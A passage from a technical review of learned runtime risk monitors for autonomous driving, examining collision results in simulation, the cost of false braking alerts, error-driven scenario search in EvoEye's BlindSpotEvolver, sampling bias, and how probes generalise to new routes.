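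| Frontal | 85.2% | 81.6% | 43.6% | 55.6% |
| Side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 30.0% | 14.8% |
| Average of the three | 63.9% | 33.3% | 26.5% | 23.7% |

RiskMonitor-G reduced the average collision rate by 40 percentage points, but the hand-written overlap rule reduced it by 31 without any training. The learned monitors helped most in frontal encounters, where the rule hardly helped.

RiskMonitor-T prevented more frontal collisions than RiskMonitor-G, although it was worse at ranking dangerous plans. This may be because it raised alerts more readily, which would help in a test where most encounters end in a crash. On the scenes used to set the thresholds, it flagged a larger share of safe plans than RiskMonitor-G in four of the five groups.

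The NeuroNCAP simulator's own baseline brakes only when UniAD detects an object in a corridor ahead of the car. It collided in 9.6% of the stationary encounters but in every frontal and side encounter, according to figures that Xiong and colleagues take from the simulator's developers. An object that comes quickly from the front or side may enter the corridor too late for the car to stop.

### The missing count of needless stops

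Xiong and colleagues do not report how often the car stopped unnecessarily. They point out that every NeuroNCAP scenario is dangerous, so the simulator cannot show how the braking would affect ordinary driving. They do not claim that the system is ready for the road.

At the chosen thresholds, RiskMonitor-G flagged between 6.1% and 19.6% of the safe plans in the five groups of scenes used to set those thresholds. Because the brake stays on once triggered, a single false alert stops the car for the rest of the run. The recorded NeuroNCAP runs average 11 scored plans. If errors were independent, a harmless drive of that length would end in a needless stop 50% of the time at the lower rate and 91% of the time at the higher one. Errors tend to cluster, so the true percentages would probably be lower, and an ordinary road might produce fewer false alerts.

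Xiong and colleagues could have used the same test to count roughly how often each monitor stopped a car that would not have crashed. They ran UniAD with and without each monitor from the same random seeds, and UniAD alone avoided a collision in about 430 of its 1,000 runs. The count would be the number of matching runs in which the monitor triggered the brake.

A second useful comparison would be with a car that brakes at the first opportunity in every run. It would probably avoid most of the stationary obstacles by stopping far from them, but it would be useless for transport. The collision rate alone cannot distinguish it from a car with a good monitor.

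### Why a needless hard stop is dangerous

If a false alarm makes the car brake, the driver behind sees no reason for it and has no warning. Suppose the ego vehicle and a following car are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart. The ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The following car hits the ego vehicle 2.4 seconds after the ego vehicle starts braking, at a closing speed of almost 14 m/s, or about 49 km/h.

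If the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² instead, the same driver stays at least 13 metres behind. Gentle braking makes a false alarm much less dangerous, but from 20 m/s it needs 3.8 seconds of warning instead of 1.8. An earlier warning usually means more false alarms, so a developer has to balance frequent gentle braking against rarer hard braking.

A car stopped in a motorway lane is still a danger because it is an obstacle for everyone behind it. A monitor that holds the brake indefinitely, as in the NeuroNCAP test, leaves the car there. On a real road, the car would need a rule for releasing the brake once the risk has passed, or a way to pull over.

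The car can also react in stages. At 20 m/s, it could brake at 3 m/s² for one second after a first alert. If the alert then clears, the car has lost 3 m/s of speed. If the risk grows and the car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops about 8 metres sooner than if it had spent that second at 20 m/s. Xiong and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, in which they would first calibrate the risk scores and then use weaker braking for less certain predictions.

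## How can a monitor's errors choose the next scenarios to simulate?

A learned monitor can improve with more recorded drives, but these are slow to collect. Cheng and colleagues simulated about 100 highway runs with Apollo in six hours. Many such runs add little. If the monitor already gives high scores before a certain kind of crash, ten more crashes of that kind will hardly change it.

Error-driven search uses the current monitor's prediction errors to choose new scenarios, whereas violation-seeking search chooses scenarios by how close they bring the car to a crash. In error-driven search, a harmless overtaking manoeuvre that the monitor gave a risk score of 0.8 matters much more than a crash it predicted well.

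### The loop in BlindSpotEvolver

EvoEye's search component, BlindSpotEvolver, works in six steps:

1. Train a first monitor on the runs from the initial six hours.
2. Measure the monitor's error on each of these runs.
3. Pick one of the executed scenarios at random as the "seed".
4. Choose new parameter values, either near the seed's values or from anywhere in the allowed ranges.
5. Simulate the new scenario, measure the current monitor's error on it and add the run to the collection.
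6. After 20 new runs, retrain the monitor on the whole collection and measure its error on every run again.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for another six hours. If new runs take as long as the initial ones, that is enough time for about five rounds of 20 runs on the highway and eight at the intersection. In the algorithm as Cheng and colleagues write it, runs left over after the last full round are never passed to the monitor, so with 177 new runs at the intersection, the last 17 would go unused.

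### From prediction errors to a new scenario

The error of a run x is the average distance between the monitor's scores s_i and the correct labels y_i over the run's n five-frame windows:

f(x) = (1/n) · Σ |s_i − y_i|

If the monitor scores four windows 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and only the last two are unsafe, its errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The run's error is their mean, 0.175.

BlindSpotEvolver then looks up all executed runs whose parameters lie close to the seed's, including the seed itself. It normalises their errors, in a way that Cheng and colleagues do not specify, and calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. Their sum is the potential of the neighbourhood:

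q(x) = μ(x) + σ(x)

A high mean error indicates that the monitor predicts badly throughout the neighbourhood. A high standard deviation indicates that small changes to the scenario change the error a lot, so the neighbourhood may contain other scenarios that the monitor predicts badly.

The probability of sampling near the seed is

p(x) = (q(x) + ε) / (max q + ε)

where max q is the highest potential of any executed run and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Otherwise, BlindSpotEvolver draws the new scenario evenly from the whole parameter space.

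Suppose the seed and its two neighbours have normalised errors of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.245, so the potential is 0.745. If the highest potential in the collection is 0.9, the probability of sampling locally is about 0.83. If all three errors were 0.5, the mean would be the same but the probability would drop to 0.56.

Because of the standard deviation, a neighbourhood with mixed errors can score higher than one with uniformly high errors. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 0 give a potential of 1.14, while three errors of 1 give 1.0.

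The monitor's errors still determine where the local runs go, even though the seed is picked at random. With n runs in the collection, the chance of picking a particular seed x and then sampling near it is p(x)/n, so seeds receive local runs in proportion to their potential.

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, used a similar rule to choose which stored experiences a game-playing program should train on again. If e_i is the size of the program's error on experience i, the probability of choosing it is

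P(i) = e_i^α / Σ e_k^α

With α = 0, every experience is equally likely to be sampled, and with α = 1 the probability is proportional to the error. The method beat uniform sampling on 41 of 49 Atari games. However, it only selects among stored experiences, while BlindSpotEvolver has to run a new simulation each time.

BlindSpotEvolver also differs in how it splits the budget between local and global sampling. The share of runs that it samples locally equals the average potential divided by the highest, and the rest are sampled globally. If 106 runs have a potential of 0.1 and one has 0.2, about half of the new runs will be local. If that one run has a potential of 0.6 instead, the local share falls to 17%. A single badly predicted run can shift a third of the budget from local to global sampling, a side effect that Cheng and colleagues do not discuss.

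### Missed crashes and mild doubt

The averaged error has a weakness that follows from the formula, though the EvoEye paper does not mention it: most of the frames being averaged are safe, even in a run that ends in a crash. The initial highway runs average about 400 frames, and a crash produces about 50 unsafe frames.

Suppose the monitor misses such a crash and gives all 400 frames a score of 0.05. The 50 unsafe frames each have an error of 0.95 and the 350 safe frames each have an error of 0.05, so the run's average error is about 0.16. A safe run with a steady score of 0.2 has an average error of 0.2, so it ranks above the missed crash, even though it raises no alarm if the alert threshold is above 0.2.

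BlindSpotEvolver can still search near the missed crash. If 0.20 were the highest potential and each run were its own neighbourhood, it would sample there with a probability of about 0.81. But the missed crash ranks too low for a monitor whose main task is to predict crashes. The problem is smaller at the intersection, where the initial runs average 217 frames and the same mistake gives an error of about 0.24.

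One remedy would be to average the errors over unsafe and safe frames separately, then take the mean of the two averages. The missed crash would get an error of 0.50, and the safe run would stay at 0.20. A developer who cares about alerts more than scores could instead count missed unsafe frames and false alarms at the chosen threshold.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

A high error does not always mean that the monitor can be improved. If three of ten windows that the monitor cannot distinguish precede a crash, the best score for each is 0.3, which gives an average error of 0.42. Scoring all ten at 0 would lower the average error to 0.30 but would wrongly imply that there is no risk. BlindSpotEvolver can therefore keep returning to situations where the monitor's uncertainty is justified.

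Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, object that high-loss examples are often noisy and cannot be learned. Their method selects examples by how much training on them should reduce the model's loss on other data. On a large set of clothing images from the web, it needed 18 times fewer training steps than training on randomly shuffled data. The method can choose among existing examples, whereas a driving simulator must first generate each one.

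Some of the noise comes from the simulator. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found that when the same scenario ran repeatedly in CARLA, the positions of cars and pedestrians could deviate from their average by up to 59 cm. The deviation stayed within 1 cm only if the computer's load was no more than 75% and the simulation stopped at the first collision. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of their CARLA driving scenarios were potentially "flaky", meaning that repeated runs can give different results.

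A deviation of 59 cm can turn a near miss with a 20 cm gap into a collision. BlindSpotEvolver simulates each new scenario only once, so a run's error depends partly on chance. The standard deviation in the potential can make this worse, because two nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes make the area around them look worth searching.

Simulating every scenario five times would give a steadier error, but six hours would then cover only about 20 highway scenarios instead of 100. Some runs in the noisy regions are also useful, because if similar situations end in a crash 30% of the time, the monitor needs several examples to learn that figure. Further runs become wasteful once its estimate is about right, but the averaged error does not show when that has happened.

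### Neighbourhoods with one run in them

Cheng and colleagues set the neighbourhood's radius to 20% of each parameter's range, but they do not define the distance between two scenarios. The simplest reading is that every parameter must lie within 20% of the seed's value. For one parameter, a seed in the middle of the range then has a neighbourhood that covers 40% of it. The highway scenario has 20 parameters, so the chance that a random scenario falls in the neighbourhood is

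0.4²⁰ ≈ 0.000000011

or about 1 in 91 million. With 107 initial runs, each seed will almost certainly be alone. At the intersection, with 10 parameters, the chance is about 1 in 9,500, so fewer than 2% of the 177 initial runs would have a neighbour.

On this reading, the standard deviation is zero at the start and the potential is just the seed's own error. Neighbours appear only when BlindSpotEvolver samples locally. Even if all 100 new highway runs were local, about half of the initial runs would never serve as a seed and would still have no neighbours at the end. Many of the other neighbourhoods would contain only two or three runs, too few for a reliable standard deviation. Neighbours would be more common if the distance is instead an average over all parameters. The published settings therefore do not establish how much the standard deviation affects the potential.

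A local sample is also not very close to the scenario it varies. All 20 parameters change at once, each by an average of 10% of its range. Two random scenarios differ by an average of a third of the range in each parameter, so a local sample is only about three times closer than a random scenario. If the monitor does well on the local sample, the result doesn't show which of the 20 changes made the difference.

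Cheng and colleagues call this step density-aware mutation and want it to avoid regions that the search has already explored well. Yet the formula does not count the runs in a neighbourhood, so three runs and thirty runs with the same mean and standard deviation give the same potential. Density affects the potential only indirectly, because the errors should shrink once the monitor has trained on many runs from one region.

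Engineers who choose runs for other slow simulations often measure the gaps between completed runs directly. *Adaptive surrogate modeling for high-dimensional spatio-temporal output* (Kapusuzoglu, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2026) studies simulations of a gas turbine blade and reviews earlier methods of this kind. Some divide the input space into cells, each containing all points closer to one completed run than to any other. They combine the size of each cell, which is larger where there are fewer runs, with a measure of how hard that region is to predict. Cell sizes would be harder to use with 20 parameters and about 100 runs, because almost all of the space would be far from every run.

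### Measuring the errors again after each update

A run's error can change whenever the monitor is retrained. Suppose a run has an error of 0.5, and the monitor then trains on it and several similar runs. The error may fall to 0.1. If BlindSpotEvolver still used the old value, it would keep simulating scenarios near a weakness the monitor no longer has. Retraining can also make the monitor worse on other runs, and BlindSpotEvolver would miss this if it relied on their old, low errors.

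Other methods use outdated errors. Schaul and colleagues update an experience's error only when the program trains on it again, which may not happen for a very long time if the first error was low. *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) chooses game levels for a program to practise on, and it addresses the same problem by sometimes choosing levels that the program has not played for a while.

BlindSpotEvolver stores Apollo's messages from each run, so a new monitor can score every run again without another simulation. At 2.49 milliseconds per window, scoring the 43,128 frames of the initial highway data takes less than two minutes. The recordings stay valid because the monitor never influenced the driving. If its alerts had made the car brake, a new monitor could have led to a different drive.

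The refreshed errors have a different flaw, which Cheng and colleagues do not address. BlindSpotEvolver measures them after the monitor has trained on the same runs. With so few highway crashes to learn from, the monitor could partly memorise them, and would then have a low error on a recorded crash but still miss a slightly different one. The errors that guide the first round are all measured on training data. A new run's first score is fairer because the monitor has not yet trained on that run, but the next update replaces it with a score measured after training.

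This mixture distorts the comparison between runs. During a round, the newest runs will tend to have higher errors simply because the monitor has not trained on them. They may set the highest potential and so reduce local sampling around all older seeds.

*Cross-validation based adaptive sampling for Gaussian process models* (2020) avoids this by leaving out one run at a time, fitting the model to the rest and measuring the error on the missing run. It covers simulations that always return the same result for the same input. Applied literally to EvoEye, the method would require 107 trainings after the first six hours. A version that needs less computation would divide the runs into five groups and train five monitors, each without one group. Each run's error would then come from a current monitor that was not trained on that run. For such a small network, five trainings would probably take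 little computation compared with the simulations.

### How chosen scenarios change the risk score

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, distinguish this overfitting from a second bias, which arises because the chosen training data no longer matches the population of interest. For EvoEye, that population is the set of scenarios drawn evenly from the parameter ranges.

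Suppose a car driving alongside looks the same to the monitor in two regions of the scenario space. In region A, this view precedes a crash 40% of the time, and in region B 5% of the time. If both regions supply the same number of examples, training pushes the score towards 0.23. If the search takes three quarters of the examples from region A, the score moves towards 0.31. The monitor then overstates the risk for scenarios drawn equally from the two regions, where the crash rate is still about 23%. The search could also lower the score if it collected many safe runs that the monitor had scored high.

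A simple correction exists when only the share of unsafe frames changes. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the formula

s′ = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·u), with r = π / π_train and u = (1 − π) / (1 − π_train)

where s is the monitor's score, s′ the corrected score, π the share of unsafe frames in the reference population and π_train their share in the training data. If the search raised the share on the highway from 4.1% to 8%, a score of 0.30 would become 0.17.

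The formula assumes that the mix of situations within the unsafe frames, and within the safe frames, has not changed. Error-driven search changes both mixes on purpose. Liu tested a case where the assumption fails, using SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending real ones. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 9.0 percentage points without the formula's correction and 9.6 with it. Fitting a second function on held-out data to convert scores into observed frequencies reduced the gap to 2.6 points, but AUROC fell from 86.3% to 83.5%. Those tests used decision-tree models on tabular data, so the figures do not carry over to a driving monitor.

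Another option is to give each run a training weight that shrinks as its chance of selection grows. Farquhar and colleagues prove that suitable weights remove the bias from an estimate of a fixed model's average loss, as long as every candidate has some chance of selection. BlindSpotEvolver broadly meets that condition because it keeps sampling globally. Schaul and colleagues use a similar weight,

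w_i = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored experiences. With β = 0 there is no correction and with β = 1 it is complete. They start at 0.4 or 0.5 and raise β to 1 by the end of training.

Fully correcting the sampling bias would defeat the purpose of the highway search. If a neighbourhood covers 1/91,000,000 of the space, a seed with a local probability of 0.83 in a collection of 107 runs makes scenarios near it about 700,000 times as likely as under even sampling. The correction would give each local run a weight of about 1/700,000, so the monitor would learn almost nothing from it. Farquhar and colleagues also found that removing the bias when training neural networks can be useless or harmful, because the bias can help the networks perform better on new data.

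Correcting the scores after training is therefore more promising than reweighting the runs. The developer would keep the extra examples and fit the conversion function on evenly sampled runs, although EvoEye's highway validation set has only six crashes, which is few for fitting that function.

The shift in scores matters less if the monitor only gives a yes-or-no alert. Cheng and colleagues choose each monitor's threshold on evenly sampled validation runs, so a general rise in the scores mostly raises the threshold too. The shift matters more if the car brakes harder as the score rises, or uses the score to weigh the risk of a crash against the harm of a needless stop. Researchers rarely check for such a shift. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods that rebalance training data, found that none of the 71 empirical studies it covered reported how well the predicted probabilities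 matched reality.

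## Does error-driven search beat random and crash-seeking search?

Error-driven search is worthwhile only if its runs improve the monitor more than those a simpler method would collect in the same time. The simplest method, uniform sampling, draws every parameter evenly from its range and ignores earlier results. It wastes time on uneventful drives, but its training data has the same distribution as a test set drawn the same way.

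### What the other methods look for

Violation-seeking search looks for crashes. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the most promising scenarios and varies them. It changes the manoeuvres of other vehicles to reduce the ego vehicle's "safety potential" along its projected path. According to *DriveFuzz* (2022), a rival testing tool, AV-Fuzzer favours scenarios in which the ego vehicle gets closer to other vehicles, and it counts only collisions between vehicles. *SAVME* (Schlichting, Boord and colleagues, 2023) says such work usually aims to find as many failures as possible in a given time.

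Near-miss search starts from drives that ended safely. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2024) presents Foresee, a tool that looks for the riskiest moments in such a drive. It picks out road users who crossed the ego vehicle's path nearby. For those who came close without crossing, it adds small errors to the ego vehicle's speed and turning rate and checks whether any of the resulting paths passes within 2 metres of them. Foresee then cuts out a few seconds around each risky moment and simulates four variations, for example with a car in place of a bicycle.

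Naziri and colleagues tested Foresee in CARLA on InterFuser, a learned driving system, using 103 drives that had ended without a failure. With ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per drive, Foresee produced an average of 93.7 collisions. Choosing the moments with SelfOracle, the image-reconstruction monitor, produced 65, and choosing them at random produced 32.7. Foresee found 44% more collisions than SelfOracle and 187% more than random choice. The paper's abstract gives 63.87% and 124.14%, which do not follow from these figures. SelfOracle was at a disadvantage because it had trained on only 151 images, less than eight seconds of driving.

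Foresee found collisions about four times as fast as starting a clip at every second of every drive. That approach found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours of simulation, or 3.5 an hour, while Foresee ran for 6.4 hours and found 14.6 an hour. Naziri and colleagues used these collisions to test the driving system and did not train a monitor on them. The clips could be useful for training one, because each near miss comes with very similar runs that end in a crash. But training could be difficult if the outcome depends on tiny differences that are missing from the monitor's input.

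Counterexample-guided learning is the method closest to EvoEye's search. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems with learned components, keeps an "error table" of simulated runs that break a requirement, and can use it to guide later sampling or add to a training set. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) describes how to apply the idea to a monitor. The toolkit runs the system with and without a candidate monitor, collects the false alarms and misses, and uses them to correct the monitor. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) evaluates this kind of refinement in a driving case, with a monitor that predicts whether the system is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. EvoEye's claim to be the first self-improving monitor is therefore limited to complete driving systems such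 as Apollo.

In 2021, Torfah and colleagues tested a monitor that had learned from a fixed set of 500 aircraft-taxiing simulations. Its inputs were the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. The aircraft still left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where black skid marks covered the centreline. The team solved this by giving the monitor information about skid marks. More simulations would not have helped, because the monitor's original inputs could not distinguish a clean stretch of runway from one with skid marks.

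### Why a foreseen crash teaches little

The training loss shows why a crash that the monitor already predicts has little effect on it. If a is the number that FusionMonitor converts into the risk score s, ℓ the cross-entropy loss and y the correct label, the slope of the loss is

dℓ/da = s − y

This slope determines how strongly the window raises or lowers *a* in training. If an unsafe window has a score of 0.95, the slope is −0.05. If its score is 0.05, the slope is −0.95, so the missed window has 19 times the effect. BlindSpotEvolver calculates a run's error as the average size of this slope over all the run's windows.

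Violation-seeking search does not favor crashes that the monitor missed, and it may even favor those the monitor predicted. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) evaluates one such method on a simulated braking system. A failure predictor scores many possible starting conditions, and the simulator runs the one with the highest predicted chance of a crash. In a scenario with a slippery patch of road, random search needed an average of 30,298 simulations to find a failure, and the predictor-guided search needed 24. This is an excellent result for testing the brakes, but if the predictor were itself the monitor to be improved, the method would mostly supply crashes that it had already predicted.

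Crash-seeking search can also find the same weakness many times. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 20,635 tests of Apollo's planner and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes, an average of about 35 per cause. This average may overstate the repetition for testing a monitor, because one planning fault can cause trouble in different kinds of traffic.

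More crashes can still help when a monitor has seen very few. EvoEye's highway training data contains only 36 collisions, so even a familiar type of crash might add useful information. At the intersection, 77% of the initial training runs already end in a collision, so searching for more is less useful.

### Six more hours of simulation

Cheng and colleagues started each method from the same initial data and gave it six more hours of simulation. They then tested the retrained monitors on the original test set. The table includes the first monitor, which had no further training. The false-positive rates are derived from the published precision and recall.

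| Logical scenario | Search | F1 (5% target) | Recall (5% target) | Actual FPR (5% target) | F1 (1% target) | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway cut-in | None | 30.1% | 48.9% | 7.0% | 29.1% | 77.4% | 21.9% |
| | Uniform | 30.0% | 42.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% | 73.5% | 19.6% |
| | AV-Fuzzer | 28.4% | 39.9% | 5.5% | 26.5% | 72.3% | 19.8% |
| | Error-driven | 34.4% | 56.4% | 6.8% | 35.7% | 80.0% | 29.7% |
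| Unprotected intersection | None | 67.8% | 64.8% | 4.8% | 39.0% | 91.8% | 71.8% |
| | Uniform | 69.3% | 69.5% | 5.6% | 55.4% | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| | AV-Fuzzer | 68.1% | 65.8% | 4.9% | 49.8% | 92.5% | 71.8% |
| | Error-driven | 71.5% | 75.0% | 6.2% | 61.5% | 94.3% | 77.4% |

Error-driven search has the highest F1, AUROC and average precision in both scenarios. Its lead in recall is less clear, because at the 5% target it also flagged more safe frames than uniform sampling or AV-Fuzzer did. The fairest comparison is the intersection scenario at the 1% target, where error-driven search and uniform sampling both wrongly flagged about 1.6% of safe frames. Recall there was 48.4% for error-driven search and 42.0% for uniform sampling.

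Most of the improvement at that setting came from having more data, however it was collected, since the F1-score rose by 16.4 points with uniform sampling and by 22.5 with error-driven search. Part of both gains came from looser thresholds, as the first monitor had flagged only 0.7% of the safe frames. AV-Fuzzer, the crash-seeking search, did worse than uniform sampling on every summary measure at the intersection, so uniform sampling is the harder baseline to beat there.

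On the highway, the monitor's AUROC fell from 77.4% to 73.5% after six more hours of uniform sampling, which is odd because the sampling should have added examples of the same kind of traffic as the test set. The first monitor may have scored unusually high by chance. When Cheng and colleagues changed its input from five frames to three or seven, its AUROC was 73.0% or 74.3%, close to the result after uniform sampling. If a typical first monitor would score about 74%, uniform sampling did no harm and error-driven search gained more than the table shows. But in that case chance can also move AUROC by three or four points, so a single 6.5-point lead over uniform sampling is weaker evidence for error-driven search.

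### The frames that the first monitor missed

Cheng and colleagues also built a "hard set" from the unsafe frames that the first monitor had missed, together with the safe frames from the same runs. These are the results at the 5% target:

| Logical scenario | Search | F1 | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway cut-in | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.6% |
| | Uniform | 11.7% | 13.5% | 59.4% |
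| | AV-Fuzzer | 10.8% | 12.9% | 58.1% |
| | Error-driven | 22.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% |
| Unprotected intersection | None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 84.6% |
| | Uniform | 42.7% | 38.8% | 89.8% |
| | AV-Fuzzer | 37.2% | 30.2% | 87.0% |
| | Error-driven | 48.4% | 47.9% | 90.9% |

The first monitor scores zero by construction, since every unsafe frame in the set was chosen because that monitor missed it. A copy trained on the same data from a different random start would probably catch some of them, so the rise from 0% to 22.2% does not measure how much the search helped. Comparing error-driven search with uniform sampling is more informative, and on the highway its F1-score is nearly double that of uniform sampling. The "up to 13.2 F1 points" in the paper's abstract also comes from this set. At the 1% target on the highway, error-driven search scored 25.7% and AV-Fuzzer scored 12.5%.

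The first monitor's AUROC of 84.6% at the intersection shows that it usually scored the frames it missed higher than safe ones, though still below the alert threshold. Many of these scores were close to the threshold, so lowering it would have caught some of the missed frames without retraining. On the highway, the AUROC was 59.6%, so the monitor's scores barely separated missed frames from safe ones.

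The hard set also leaves out every unsafe frame that the first monitor caught, so it cannot show how many of those frames were missed after retraining. If the hard set comes from the test set, as its description suggests, combining the two tables gives a rough estimate. On the highway, the first monitor caught about 607 unsafe frames and missed 635. The monitor retrained after error-driven search caught about 200 of those misses but lost about 105 of the frames caught before. The one retrained after uniform sampling caught about 85 of the misses and lost about 165 of the earlier catches. Error-driven search seems to have helped partly by preserving more of the earlier catches, although the looser threshold of its monitor would also reduce the losses.

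At the 5% target, the first monitor had already raised an alert in nearly every run with a collision, so most of these missed frames do not belong to missed crashes. The monitor's main problem was false alarms in safe highway runs. Cheng and colleagues report the retraining results only by frame, so it is unknown whether error-driven search reduced the number of safe runs with an alert. They also do not report new median warning times.

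### Which part of the search helps?

Cheng and colleagues removed two parts of BlindSpotEvolver, one at a time: the feedback from prediction errors, and density awareness (the rule for choosing between sampling near an earlier run and sampling from the whole space). The F1-scores are for the 5% target, and the table repeats the uniform results for comparison.

| Search | Highway F1 | Highway AUROC | Highway average precision | Intersection F1 | Intersection AUROC | Intersection average precision |
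|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 34.4% | 80.0% | 29.7% | 71.5% | 94.3% | 77.4% |
| Without error feedback | 30.6% | 79.5% | 24.0% | 68.2% | 92.5% | 74.1% |
| Without density awareness | 28.6% | 80.0% | 25.0% | 70.8% | 94.2% | 77.3% |
| Uniform | 30.0% | 73.5% | 19.6% | 69.3% | 93.6% | 74.6% |

Without error feedback, F1 falls by 3.8 points on the highway and 3.3 at the intersection. Cheng and colleagues conclude from this that prediction errors guide the search well. The intersection results support that conclusion, because the search without feedback does slightly worse there than uniform sampling on all three measures.

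On the highway, however, the version without feedback keeps almost the whole lead in AUROC, scoring 79.5%, six points above uniform sampling. Because this version doesn't use the monitor's errors, something else must explain most of that lead. Sampling near earlier runs might help by itself, or the difference could be due to chance. The training schedule could also matter, because BlindSpotEvolver updates its monitor after every 20 runs, and Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the monitors for uniform sampling and AV-Fuzzer had the same number of updates. Feedback does seem to improve the monitor's highest scores, since average precision drops by 5.7 points without it.

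The results for density awareness are harder to explain. Removing it lowers the F1-score by 5.8 points on the highway but only 0.7 at the intersection. A larger drop at the intersection would be more natural, because highway runs have twice as many parameters and so probably have fewer neighbours to compare. AUROC does not change on the highway, and the F1-score depends on a single threshold from only 25 validation runs, so a shift in that threshold may account for part of the 5.8 points. Cheng and colleagues also do not say what replaced the removed parts, which makes both comparisons difficult to interpret.

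Cheng and colleagues applied the same search to their autoencoder. Its F1-score fell from 7.5% to 6.6% on the highway and rose from 27.2% to 28.7% at the intersection. They conclude that the search needs a monitor that can learn from the new runs. The autoencoder could learn little from them because it trains only on collision-free frames, which leaves out the part of each run that shows what precedes a crash. If the search finds a near miss, training on it teaches the autoencoder to reconstruct dangerous traffic better, which lowers the risk score for similar scenes. The result shows that error-driven search does not suit this kind of monitor, but not how much capacity a supervised monitor needs.

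### How strong is the comparison?

Cheng and colleagues ran each retraining experiment three times but do not report how much the results varied between runs. Three runs are also too few for a firm conclusion, because even if all three error-driven monitors beat all three uniform ones, two equally good methods would produce that result by chance one time in 20.

The repetitions also share one test set. Each highway collision supplies about 50 unsafe frames, so the rise in recall from 48.9% to 56.4% equals the unsafe frames from about two crashes, and the lead over uniform sampling equals those from three to four. Resampling whole runs, as Xiong and colleagues did with whole scenes for RiskMonitor, would show how much these differences depend on a few crashes. The intersection has 99 collisions and gives steadier figures, but the lead over uniform sampling is smaller there.

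Methods given the same six hours can collect different amounts of data. If a run stops at the crash, a method that finds more crashes fits in more runs and collects a larger share of unsafe frames. Cheng and colleagues do not report how many runs, collisions or unsafe frames each method collected. Error-driven search may have beaten uniform sampling on the highway because it chose more informative crashes, or only because it found more of them. Giving extra weight to the unsafe frames in a uniform sample would help separate the two explanations.

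The comparison also omits the standard alternative from machine learning, active learning by uncertainty, which chooses examples that are hard for the model to classify. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Junges, Seshia and Torfah on active learning of runtime monitors, so the idea is already known in this field. FusionMonitor cannot judge a scenario before the scenario runs, because it needs Apollo's messages. But BlindSpotEvolver could use uncertainty instead of the error to choose where to sample next, for example by averaging s·(1 − s), which is highest when the score s is 0.5.

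A search guided by error can find confident misses that a search guided by uncertainty would overlook. If the monitor gives a score s of 0.02 just before a crash, its error is 0.98 but its uncertainty, s·(1 − s), is only about 0.02. The simulator already supplies the correct label, so it makes sense to use it. But the two measures mostly agree on frames with scores near 0.5, and Cheng and colleagues do not report how many of the monitor's mistakes were confident ones. If most had scores near 0.5, as the hard set suggests for the intersection, a search guided by uncertainty might do about as well there.

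## Do results from simulation hold on other roads and other driving systems?

Researchers usually train and test a monitor in the same simulator, with the same driving system and the same kind of traffic. A monitor in a real car has to work on roads that weren't in its training data, with real sensors and with software that developers keep updating. If it relies on the driving system's list of detected objects, it also has to handle objects missing from that list.

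### New routes in the same simulator

Liang and colleagues tested the Structured Representation Probe on new routes by running the unchanged planners and trained probes on 220 newer Bench2Drive routes and 20 routes from the CARLA Leaderboard, a benchmark for driving systems. The table compares the results with those on the 44 original test routes. On each set of routes, the alert threshold flags at most 5% of the safe frames.

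| Planner | Measure | Original test routes | New Bench2Drive routes | Leaderboard routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | AUROC | 83.3% | 80.7% | 76.9% |
| | Failures caught | 49.7% | 68.1% | 73.7% |
| UniAD | AUROC | 86.8% | 86.4% | 82.9% |
| | Failures caught | 72.5% | 70.5% | 44.4% |
| VAD | AUROC | 85.3% | 92.3% | 87.8% |
| | Failures caught | 71.3% | 79.3% | 76.5% |

AUROC never fell by more than 6.4 points, and for VAD it rose. The probes therefore seem to have learned signs of failure that are not specific to the training routes.

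The share of failures caught changed more, but the Leaderboard figures come from very few failures. The published percentages match 14 of 19 failures for DriveTransformer, 8 of 18 for UniAD and 13 of 17 for VAD. If those counts are right, the 95% confidence interval for UniAD runs from about 22% to 69%, so chance could explain much of its drop.

The table slightly overstates the probes' performance because Liang and colleagues again chose each threshold on the routes being tested. With the thresholds from the original validation routes, the probes caught 69.0% to 72.3% of failures on the new Bench2Drive routes and 50.0% to 68.4% on the Leaderboard routes, though the false-positive rate changed.

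CARLA supplied the images and traffic for all three sets, so this tests only new routes. Liang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each planner. Their results support the method on three planners, but they did not test whether a probe trained on UniAD's failures could monitor VAD. FusionMonitor is similarly specific to Apollo. Cheng and colleagues say the method would suit other driving systems, but a developer would have to adapt the code that extracts the messages.

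### When the driving software improves

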